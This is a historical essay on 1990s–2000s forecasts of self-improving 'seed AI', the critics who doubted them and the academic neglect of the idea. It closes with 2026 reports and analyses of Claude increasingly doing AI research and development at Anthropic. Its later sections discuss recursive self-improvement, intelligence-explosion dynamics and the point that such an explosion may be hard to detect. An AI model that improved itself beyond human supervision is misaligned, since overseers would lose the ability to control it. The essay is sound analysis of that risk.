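Critics who rejected a forecast of thinking machines could mean that such machines were impossible, that they were decades away, or that the proposed method would not produce them. Only impossibility would count against all three claims that people made for seed AI. The philosopher John Searle came closest to claiming it. He argued that a computer model of the brain does not have a mind, any more than a computer model of digestion digests food. Even if he was right, his argument was no reason to expect self-improvement to fail, because a machine that only imitated an excellent programmer would still produce excellent programs, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov whether or not it thought.

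| Researcher | Claim he was addressing | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | A computer can have a mind | Impossible by computation alone |
| Most speakers at Carnegie Mellon | Machines will match people | Yes, within fifty years |
| Holland | Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts | Not without much better theory |
| Koza | The same forecasts | Evolving even small skills takes too much computing |
| Reddy | Forecasts by Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec | No, because nobody will pay |
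| Gelernter | Machines will think | Not without emotions and dreams |
| McCarthy | Human-level AI, and AI that improves itself | Possible, at a date nobody can predict |
| Minsky | The field is making progress towards general intelligence | Not by the methods in use |

Someone who expected human-level machines by 2050 was considered an enthusiast at Carnegie Mellon but would have been considered a sceptic on the SL4 mailing list. Readers therefore learned little about Yudkowsky or Goertzel from journalists who divided experts into believers and doubters.

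### Forecasts for 1985

Simon had predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Minsky wrote that "within a generation" researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. American Heritage opened its article with these forecasts, and Scientific American mentioned Simon's in its report on a conference where he spoke.

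Andrew Lias had made the same argument on the Extropians list two weeks before that conference, in a thread whose subject line accused Yudkowsky of a "whopper". He wrote that believers in human-level AI had "repeatedly embarrassed" themselves with overconfident dates, and that many outsiders therefore considered the whole venture a joke, whatever the merits of a particular line of research. Lias did not doubt that an explosion of intelligence could happen, and the prospect frightened him. He thought it might come by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow, and he used the past predictions only to criticize people who named a date.

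Leitl found this too harsh. Barring a catastrophe, he said, people could still assign probabilities. He thought the event was extremely unlikely to happen tomorrow, most likely to happen slightly after 2020, and almost sure to happen by 2050. He was right to object, because not knowing the exact date does not make every date equally likely. But he did not explain how he arrived at his probabilities, and Simon could have given equally confident ones in 1965.

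Some people went further and inferred from AI's failures that AI was impossible. McCarthy had already heard a version of this argument from the British mathematician James Lighthill. Lighthill's 1973 report, *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, persuaded the British government to stop supporting AI at nearly all universities. Lighthill acknowledged "rather respectable progress" in two of his three categories of research, but argued that if the work were any good it would have had more practical success. In a debate at the Royal Institution, McCarthy replied that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluid flow, answered that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy recalled in 2000 that Lighthill's colleagues had not given up and had since made considerable advances.

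The example is good evidence that a problem can be soluble despite decades of failure. It is less reassuring to someone with a deadline, because able people had worked on the problem for a century and still not finished.

The failures of Simon and Minsky suggest that able researchers are often confident when they are wrong. This removes most of the value of Yudkowsky's confidence as evidence, but it does not reveal a fault in his design. Suppose that one design in 100 would work, and that all 100 designers predict success within ten years. An outsider who hears one of these predictions should still give that design one chance in 100, because its designer would have made the prediction whether or not the design worked. If only half the designers of failed systems were so confident, the prediction would raise the chance to about one in 50.

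A mistaken forecast can also have considerable evidence behind it. By 1965 Simon and Newell had running programs that manipulated symbols, and they were working on a General Problem Solver meant to handle any problem that rules of thumb could solve. They abandoned it in 1967 as too ambitious. Yudkowsky offered similar dates without having a program.

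## The silence of mainstream journals and conferences

Academic researchers gave their opinions of thinking machines in lectures, interviews and magazine features, but they seem to have ignored the small projects' plans almost completely in their technical literature. No citation or review of CaTAI, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* or *Creating Friendly AI* from 1998 to 2002 has been found in the most likely places, which are the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, *AI Magazine*, and the proceedings of the field's two main conferences, AAAI (American) and IJCAI (international). This is not proof, since a passing reference could easily be missed in thousands of pages, but people who wanted the work to succeed described the same neglect.

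In February 2002 Harvey Newstrom, a member of the Extropians list, told Yudkowsky that he had asked AI experts at IBM to look at the work and "they have no idea what you are talking about". He wrote that most experts who looked at it shrugged and walked away, and that nobody had given him a meaningful evaluation. His account is second-hand, and he did not say how many experts he had asked or how much they had read. It is still probably the closest thing to an evaluation by AI specialists outside Yudkowsky's circle, and they seem to have been baffled by the work rather than found a mistake in it.

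### What the builders submitted

Yudkowsky had given journals little to judge. He told Newstrom that he was working on a piece "intended for more usual publication", but called it a brief departure from the Institute's priority of writing internal design documents so that a project could start as soon as money arrived. The piece was almost certainly *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he gave to Goertzel and Pennachin for their book. Both editors were building AI themselves and already shared his goal.

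In November 2002 Yudkowsky was "tentatively considering" a paper on the evolutionary psychology of general intelligence for the established journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. There is no sign that he had sent a paper on seed AI to any mainstream journal before then. Muehlhauser (2011) wrote in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) still had "no publications in established peer-reviewed journals".

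The Institute published *Creating Friendly AI* itself in June 2001, and in the preface Yudkowsky invited comments from "the academic and futurist communities". The Foresight Institute had earlier announced on its news site that a preliminary version was open for comment, but few AI professors were likely to see the announcement there. The front of the document carried Goertzel's praise and an endorsement from Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist who chaired Foresight. A journal editor could not have learned from either endorsement what mainstream AI researchers thought of the work.

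Pei Wang did publish in a mainstream venue, the AAAI proceedings. His two-page paper, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (Version 4.1)* (Wang, 2000), described the reasoning program he had brought to Webmind. People who tried the demonstration could test the program on new examples of their own and watch its internal workings as it ran. AAAI was therefore willing to publish work aimed at general intelligence, at least when the author had a running program and made a limited claim for it. But Wang's program was not a seed AI, and a two-page description of a demonstration is not an opinion on whether Webmind would complete a human-level mind by mid-2002.

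### Thirty-four invitations

Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea is a small test of what silence means, because he published the names of everyone he invited. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list on 17 August that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each and that 13 had responded. He counted himself in both figures, so 12 of the 33 others replied, or 36%.

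Vinge answered all 13 by name: the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, Damien Broderick, Nick Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. The 21 who sent nothing included Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the best-known AI researchers on Hanson's list, as well as the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and I. J. Good.

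The reporter's readers would have been badly misled, because at least five of the 21 took the subject seriously but sent no comment. Good, a British statistician, had proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Moravec was about to publish *Robot*, a book on how machines would surpass humanity. Drexler would endorse *Creating Friendly AI* three years later. Hal Finney and Eugene Leitl argued about these subjects on the list for years.

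Minsky may have been a sixth. He later told ZDNet, in an article excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *ZDNet on downside of AI*, that developments in AI needed considered debate and that he was encouraging AI experts to take part in Foresight's work. According to ZDNet, he also agreed that robots might soon drive people to extinction. A busy person could have ignored the invitation for many reasons, and it offered only a place in a web discussion and perhaps an excerpt in *Extropy Online*, a transhumanist magazine.

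Hanson had asked about Vinge's idea, not about seed AI. The 13 comments were in by 17 August, three weeks before Yudkowsky announced the first version of CaTAI, so the commenters could not have been judging it. Vinge noticed that they objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The replies therefore provide little evidence about whether experts thought a small team could write such a mind.

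Even Hanson, a willing critic who had organised the debate, did not get the testable analysis he wanted from Vinge, and a less patient journal referee would have had the same trouble. Hanson gave up on 16 September, writing "O.K. Uncle." He compared Vinge with Drexler, who had expressed dramatic opinions in private about how soon nanotechnology would come but, as far as Hanson knew, had never defended them in public.

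### Reasons for the neglect

Most editors and referees probably never saw the documents, since Yudkowsky published on the web and advertised mainly to transhumanists. But obscurity can't fully explain the silence of journals and conferences, because academics had also neglected the idea when well-known people proposed it. Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* that Good was an eminent academic whose article was "largely unappreciated at the time". In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published the argument about ever-faster computers that Yudkowsky later used in *Staring into the Singularity*. By Chalmers's account, most of the later discussion took place outside universities. Yudkowsky's lack of a university post hurt him, but a professor might not have done much better with the same subject.

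His vocabulary was another obstacle. Newstrom complained that Yudkowsky had invented his own concepts from scratch. Yudkowsky answered that AI lacked some of the words he needed, and that much of his terminology came from brain science. He thought an AI researcher might not recognise even a standard term such as "complex functional adaptation", which he had taken from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. He also said that "a lot of AI is just *wrong*". His defence may justify new words for a new theory, but it doesn't cover cases where good words already existed.

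Muehlhauser found several such cases in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on what goals to give an AI. Suppose a person chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which the person wants box B. Philosophers already had a large literature on what someone would want if fully informed, and Muehlhauser thought a journal would expect the author to cite it and use its terms. Yudkowsky also wrote "spread" where a philosopher would write "uncertainty", and "muddle" for "inconsistency". Muehlhauser thought that machine ethics researchers had not yet caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking from about 2001, and he blamed this partly on the Institute's failure to explain itself in their language.

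Clearer writing would still not have supplied the missing results. Yudkowsky told Newstrom that nothing "short of a demonstration" would ever convince the field of AI. He did lack one, and Wang's two-page paper shows that a running program could at least get its author into the proceedings. A theoretical paper can pass review without a program, but it needs either a narrower claim than a design for a whole mind or an argument that a referee can check.

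Sandberg, who worked at a university, urged Yudkowsky in November 2002 to join the academic discussion anyway. He said that readers judge a paper partly by its context, such as its citations and the kinds of experiment it uses, so an author whose paper is unconnected to other work has much more to prove. He feared that Yudkowsky would end up like Stephen Wolfram, working for decades in relative isolation on papers that the mainstream ignored. He also feared that somebody else would then have the same idea and develop it successfully within the field, and that Yudkowsky might be credited only in a footnote.

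Yudkowsky replied that this "wholly fails to fill me with trepidation and dread". He feared failing to build an AI, or someone else building a dangerous one first. He wanted enough people to understand the theory that they could help him build a seed AI, but he did not need most of the field to agree with it. "Academia is not the center of the world," he wrote, and if someone had to argue the case there, a sympathetic person with a doctorate could do it and get the citations.

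His choice was consistent with his goal, since answering referees would have taken months away from the project. But he wrote that he would care if someone found "a genuine bug" in the theory, and specialists are more likely than admirers to find one. He saved time by staying out of journals, but he missed criticism that might have shown him early that the design would not work. The journals' silence also cannot count as a rejection, because he had not submitted the work to them.

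The builders often blamed specialisation. Goertzel wrote in *Webmind* (2001) that AI research "almost entirely focuses on highly specialized problems". Goertzel and Pennachin opened their book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, with Minsky's remark that "only a small community has concentrated on general intelligence". Wang made the same complaint in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2006 symposium paper. All of them wanted the field to change, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but Rodney Brooks and John McCarthy had complained of much the same narrowing. An editor would have had trouble finding a referee who knew enough about language, vision, reasoning and programming to assess a design that claimed to combine them. Still, specialisation did not shut builders out entirely, since AAAI had printed Wang's work in 2000 and ran the 2006 symposium.

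Some researchers may have read enough to decide that the claims were not worth refuting. Chalmers suggested that the "highly speculative flavor" of the Singularity may have put academics off. The shrugs that Newstrom reported fit this explanation, but they fit incomprehension equally well. A researcher who thought the design hopeless had little reason to write a paper saying so, because refuting an unknown author's web document would have earned little credit.

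Silence from journals is weak evidence that a design is unsound, even if experts are good judges. Suppose journals ignore 99% of the unsound designs posted on the web and 95% of the sound ones. Being ignored then lowers the odds that a design is sound by only about 4%. A hostile review would have been much more informative, because it would have given reasons that Yudkowsky could answer and other readers could check.

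Newspapers and trade magazines did cover Webmind, and the Wall Street Journal's article brought it investors. Journalists wanted a good story, and a young software company that hoped to build a thinking machine was one whether or not it would succeed. Their coverage therefore supports the small-team claim no more than the journals' silence undermines it. The coverage does show that an interested academic could have found Webmind.

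### When academics began to respond

In May 2003, Hibbard (2003) published *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on his own University of Wisconsin web pages instead of in a journal. He accused the Institute of failing to recognise how important politics would be in making AI safe, and quoted its prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He took the Institute's subject seriously less than two years after it published *Creating Friendly AI*, but this objection concerned who should control a powerful AI, not whether a few programmers could write one.

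The builders meanwhile created venues of their own. Goertzel and Pennachin said their book was meant to fill "an apparent gap in the scientific literature". It was already far behind schedule in November 2002 and did not appear until 2007. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a workshop on artificial general intelligence in 2006 and a conference in 2008, both of which he helped to organise. People who wanted to publish on general intelligence no longer had to persuade a specialised conference that it was a proper subject, but their referees were now more likely to share their hopes.

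In a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers wrote that one might expect the Singularity to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers greatly, but that "in practice, this has not been the case". He listed a few exceptions, including the work of Bostrom, Hanson and Moravec and the symposia that Hofstadter had organised at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. Chalmers had been interested in such ideas since he was a student, but he began to work on them seriously after an invitation to speak at the Singularity Institute's 2009 Singularity Summit, rather than in response to a technical paper.

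Other academics soon joined in. In November 2010 the editors of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a planned volume of essays and critical commentaries, quoted Chalmers's remark that people should take the argument seriously (*Motivation (David Chalmers)*, 2010). They hoped their book would help change the situation he described.

They were taking up a more cautious argument than the one Yudkowsky had made a decade earlier. Chalmers argued that human-level AI would come "before long", followed by machines somewhat more intelligent than people and then machines far beyond them, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevented it. He allowed "before long" to mean within centuries, and each of the next two steps to take decades. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years because he thought nobody had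 come close to finding the right algorithms. He quoted Yudkowsky's 1996 essay on ever-faster computers, which Yudkowsky had since marked obsolete, and noted that it had predicted a Singularity by 2021. Chalmers defended the possibility of human-level AI and of improvement far beyond it, but his argument did not depend on a small team being able to write the first such program.

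## How the forecasts and objections fared after 2001

Nobody built a seed AI by 2006, Yudkowsky's most optimistic date, or by his deadline of 2010. Webmind closed more than a year before its own forecast date of mid-2002. The Singularity Institute's 2001 forecast ran to 2020, and nobody had built one by then either. Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned web archive of failed predictions, lists the Institute's forecast under 2010, the later of the two years the Institute considered most likely. That is a little unfair, since the forecast ran for another decade.

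### What a missed date can prove

A missed date is evidence against people who were confident of it, but it says little about which of their critics judged better. Suppose that in 2000 a believer gave a small team a 70% chance of building a seed AI by 2020, a mild critic gave it 10%, and a harsh critic gave it 1%. Their probabilities of failure were therefore 30%, 90% and 99%. The mild critic thought failure three times as likely as the believer did, but the harsh critic thought it only 1.1 times as likely as the mild critic did. The failure therefore can't settle whether Burkhead, who compared the forecasters to Scientologists, judged any better than Hanson, who asked them for an argument.

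Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, distinguished predictions that give a date from plans, which state that a certain method will work, and scenarios, which state what will follow if some condition is met. Yudkowsky had made all three. His date was 2010, his plan was for programmers to write a mind module by module, and his scenario was that a program able to redesign itself would quickly surpass human ability. The date and the plan failed, while the scenario remained untested because nobody had built the program it required.

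Armstrong and colleagues also found that predicted dates for AI varied widely and that experts' dates looked no different from other people's. A professor's date for human-level AI therefore deserved little more trust than Yudkowsky's. Their best example of a forecast that people had good reason to trust but that proved wrong comes from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers expected quick progress in AI. By every reasonable measure, the organisers should have been more reliable than the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field, but they were badly wrong and much of his criticism proved right. Someone who ignored a self-taught nineteen-year-old's plan for a superintelligence in 1999 was following a sensible rule, but the same rule would have led people to ignore Dreyfus.

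Hanson's own forecast does poorly on one of their tests, which is to ask whether a model would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They applied it to a 2008 version of his argument that past jumps in the growth rate show roughly when to expect the next. Farming and industry could easily have begun much earlier or later, which would have changed the predicted date. His 1998 paper has a similar weakness because it also projected historical growth trends forward.

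The dates in old forecasts also tend to move later as forecasters revise them. In a study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) traced the dates given by I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected the explosion in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which put his central date 15 years later than in 1959.

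Muehlhauser found no survey of when experts expected human-level AI between 1972 and 2005. In the 1972 survey, 27% of 67 computer scientists expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Without a newer survey, nobody in 2000 could have known what most AI researchers expected. Counting published forecasts would not have helped much, because people who read and quote one another can easily share a mistake, and about 70% of the forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from three groups, one of them a "tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s".

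Muehlhauser also guessed that he would have found Dreyfus's case against the early optimists persuasive at the time, but he could not be confident of it. Anyone who now finds the flaws in CaTAI obvious likewise cannot be sure they would have seen them then, since it is hard to forget how things turned out.

### The builders on their earlier selves

In December 2004 Justin Corwin, from Peter Voss's company A2I2, posted an essay to SL4 on how to explain the economic value of AI to investors. His group was working on "low animal intelligence", and he expected slow progress with long plateaus. He did not think anyone would solve AI fast, or that "few people with no money" could do it at all. So a member of one of the small projects rejected the small-team claim, at least for unfunded teams. In his own 2001 account, Goertzel had blamed a lack of money and an inefficient engine but kept faith in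 the goal.

Yudkowsky complained in reply that Corwin had left out recursive self-improvement. He was still bold about dates, listing greater-than-human intelligence within 20 years and recursive self-improvement within 10 among the thoughts that academics lacked the daring to consider. But he had changed his mind about method. He missed the days when he thought he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He now wanted a complete theory of why each algorithm worked, because he considered a benevolent AI much harder to build than a merely self-improving one.

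He also said he had learned "the hard way" that nobody can tell how difficult a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it. By that standard, he had no basis for his 1998 estimate that a Manhattan Project could produce a superhuman scientist in five years. Moravec also had no firm basis for saying that ten researchers would be too few, though later events have fit his guess much better.

Yudkowsky published a series of essays about his mistakes in September 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he wrote that his more embarrassing error was taking "a mysterious view of morality". He had argued in 1997 that a superintelligence would be moral. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he reassessed his 1997 AI proposals in late 2002. These essays are mainly about whether success would have been a disaster, whereas his critics on the Extropians list had mostly doubted that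 he would succeed. He conceded their point most clearly through action, when his institute gave up trying to build the first general AI and turned to warning about it. According to Boys Who Cried AI, he has also publicly called forecasts like the one from 2001 an error.

Some outsiders remained dismissive. Introducing the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan counted Yudkowsky among "smart people who believe things I find preposterous". He added that an earlier interview, in 2008, had not gone well.

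Hanson kept arguing with Yudkowsky. They debated on their blog in late 2008, mostly about whether a single project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world or whether many would rise together. Near the end, Hanson posted "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky posted "What I Think, If Not Why". Hanson had made a similar challenge in his emails of September 1998. The arguments were longer by 2008, but there was still no self-improving program on which to test them. The two debated again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky then wrote "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which fills about 150 pages of the volume that collects the debate.

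### Trained, not written

The general-purpose AI models of the 2020s settled several of the other disputes. Their developers start with a neural network that can do nothing useful, run it on enormous amounts of text and other data, and gradually adjust billions of numbers inside it to reduce its errors. People write the training program, but the model's concepts and knowledge come from training. Yudkowsky's plan to write modules for different fields and connect them played no part in their development.

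His critics were not all right either, and few of them were right about everything.

| Critic | Objection or forecast | What held up | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leitl | Nobody can code a mind by hand; breed one | Developers did not hand-code these models | Training, not artificial evolution, produced them |
| Gingell | Start with a general learning system | One training method works on many kinds of data | The system did not first need cameras and limbs |
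| Fehlinger | A mind needs a lifetime of experience, and probably a body | Models need vast amounts of data | Models learned from text without a body |
| Moravec | Computing power sets the pace; ten people are too few | Both points | He expected robots with a mouse's abilities before machines that reason |
| Koza | Evolving even tiny skills takes too much computing | Training is very expensive | Developers pay once, then copy the model, as Kurzweil had answered |
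| Holland | Researchers will not get far without much better theory | Nobody has a full theory of intelligence | The models arrived anyway |
| Reddy | Society won't invest billions in superhuman machines | Nothing | Investors have put in many billions |

Yudkowsky shared Holland's mistaken belief that progress required a theory, and his small team was credible only if he had found that theory. Developers instead made progress largely by building bigger systems, seeing what went wrong and trying again. This takes a lot of money and many people, which a small nonprofit did not have.

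Small groups did contribute ideas. McCarthy had said that AI needed fundamental new ideas, and eight people supplied one in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's leading models. But their paper described a system for translating languages, and large organisations spent years and huge sums turning the design into general-purpose AI. The small-team claim required the same few people to have the idea and build the complete AI.

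One of Yudkowsky's less popular opinions, that programming would suit machines more than it suits people, has fared better. Programming became one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI did well. Models learned it from examples of code and from practice, so no one had to build a codic cortex. Fehlinger had asked what a seed AI would read if its mind had no source code. A modern model can write and test the code that trains its successor, so it does not need to read its own mind.

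### AI at work on AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

An eightfold increase in code yields a smaller increase in research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that under standard economic assumptions, such an increase in code still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. The company thought the real figure was somewhat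 lower.

One of Anthropic's tests comes close to what Yudkowsky described in 1998. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. EURISKO, by contrast, produced only bugs when it changed the instructions that controlled it.

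Claude was less impressive at deciding what to try. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong approach. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the newest model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other points, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

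In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from below 1% in February, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. To make the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into types. Claude investigated how people and AI did each type, and a separate Claude graded the AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

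METR then measured whether this help was speeding up progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement, a combined benchmark score rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

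Even specialists had not expected this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasts in this field can evidently be too low as well as too high.

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can grade. Gingell had asked in 2000 how a program could tell which changes to itself were improvements, and this limit suggests it was a good question. Claude performs best when someone has supplied a test, such as running time. People at Anthropic still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust.

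### Ability against difficulty

These figures support Yudkowsky's view that AI can speed up the work of improving AI, which Hanson had only partly disputed, and the effect is large enough to measure. They also support Hanson's argument that progress is mostly an accumulation of small gains spread across many people. Anthropic similarly says that ideas as big as the transformer arrive years apart and that "most progress is incremental" in between. The AI that does this work is also part of a large company, not an isolated program rewriting itself.

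Hanson's main question in 1998 was why an AI's abilities should grow faster than its problems get harder. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much now depends on the answer. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If computing power grows only as fast as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour (3²). With other reasonable assumptions, Cotra got as little as four times as much.

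Cotra then allowed for the effect Hanson had described. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. This adjustment raised the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelve times Anthropic's staff informally reported.

Whether faster progress will itself cause further acceleration is a separate question. At twice the old pace, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one. If every further two years' worth doubles the pace again, the next stretch takes six months, the one after it takes three, and the whole series adds up to one more year. *Staring into the Singularity* makes the same calculation with different numbers, and Cotra also says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

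If each doubling of the pace instead takes twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year. Growth is still very fast, but the pace never becomes infinite. If the problems get harder more quickly than that, the acceleration fades. One year at about twice the old pace fits all three cases, as did the early progress of Hanson's self-improving engineer.

Evidence about bottlenecks is mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including details of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how far off the next one might be. Anthropic has described one bottleneck: Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. Max More had expected this kind of delay,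 with slower people and companies holding up a fast machine.

For the same reason, nobody has yet tested Yudkowsky's claim about a program that does all the work on itself. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs its own successor without human help, and said it had not reached that point. The acceleration of 2026 has been gradual enough to follow from month to month, which Yudkowsky had thought would take a remarkable coincidence. This does not refute him, because people were still doing part of the work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.
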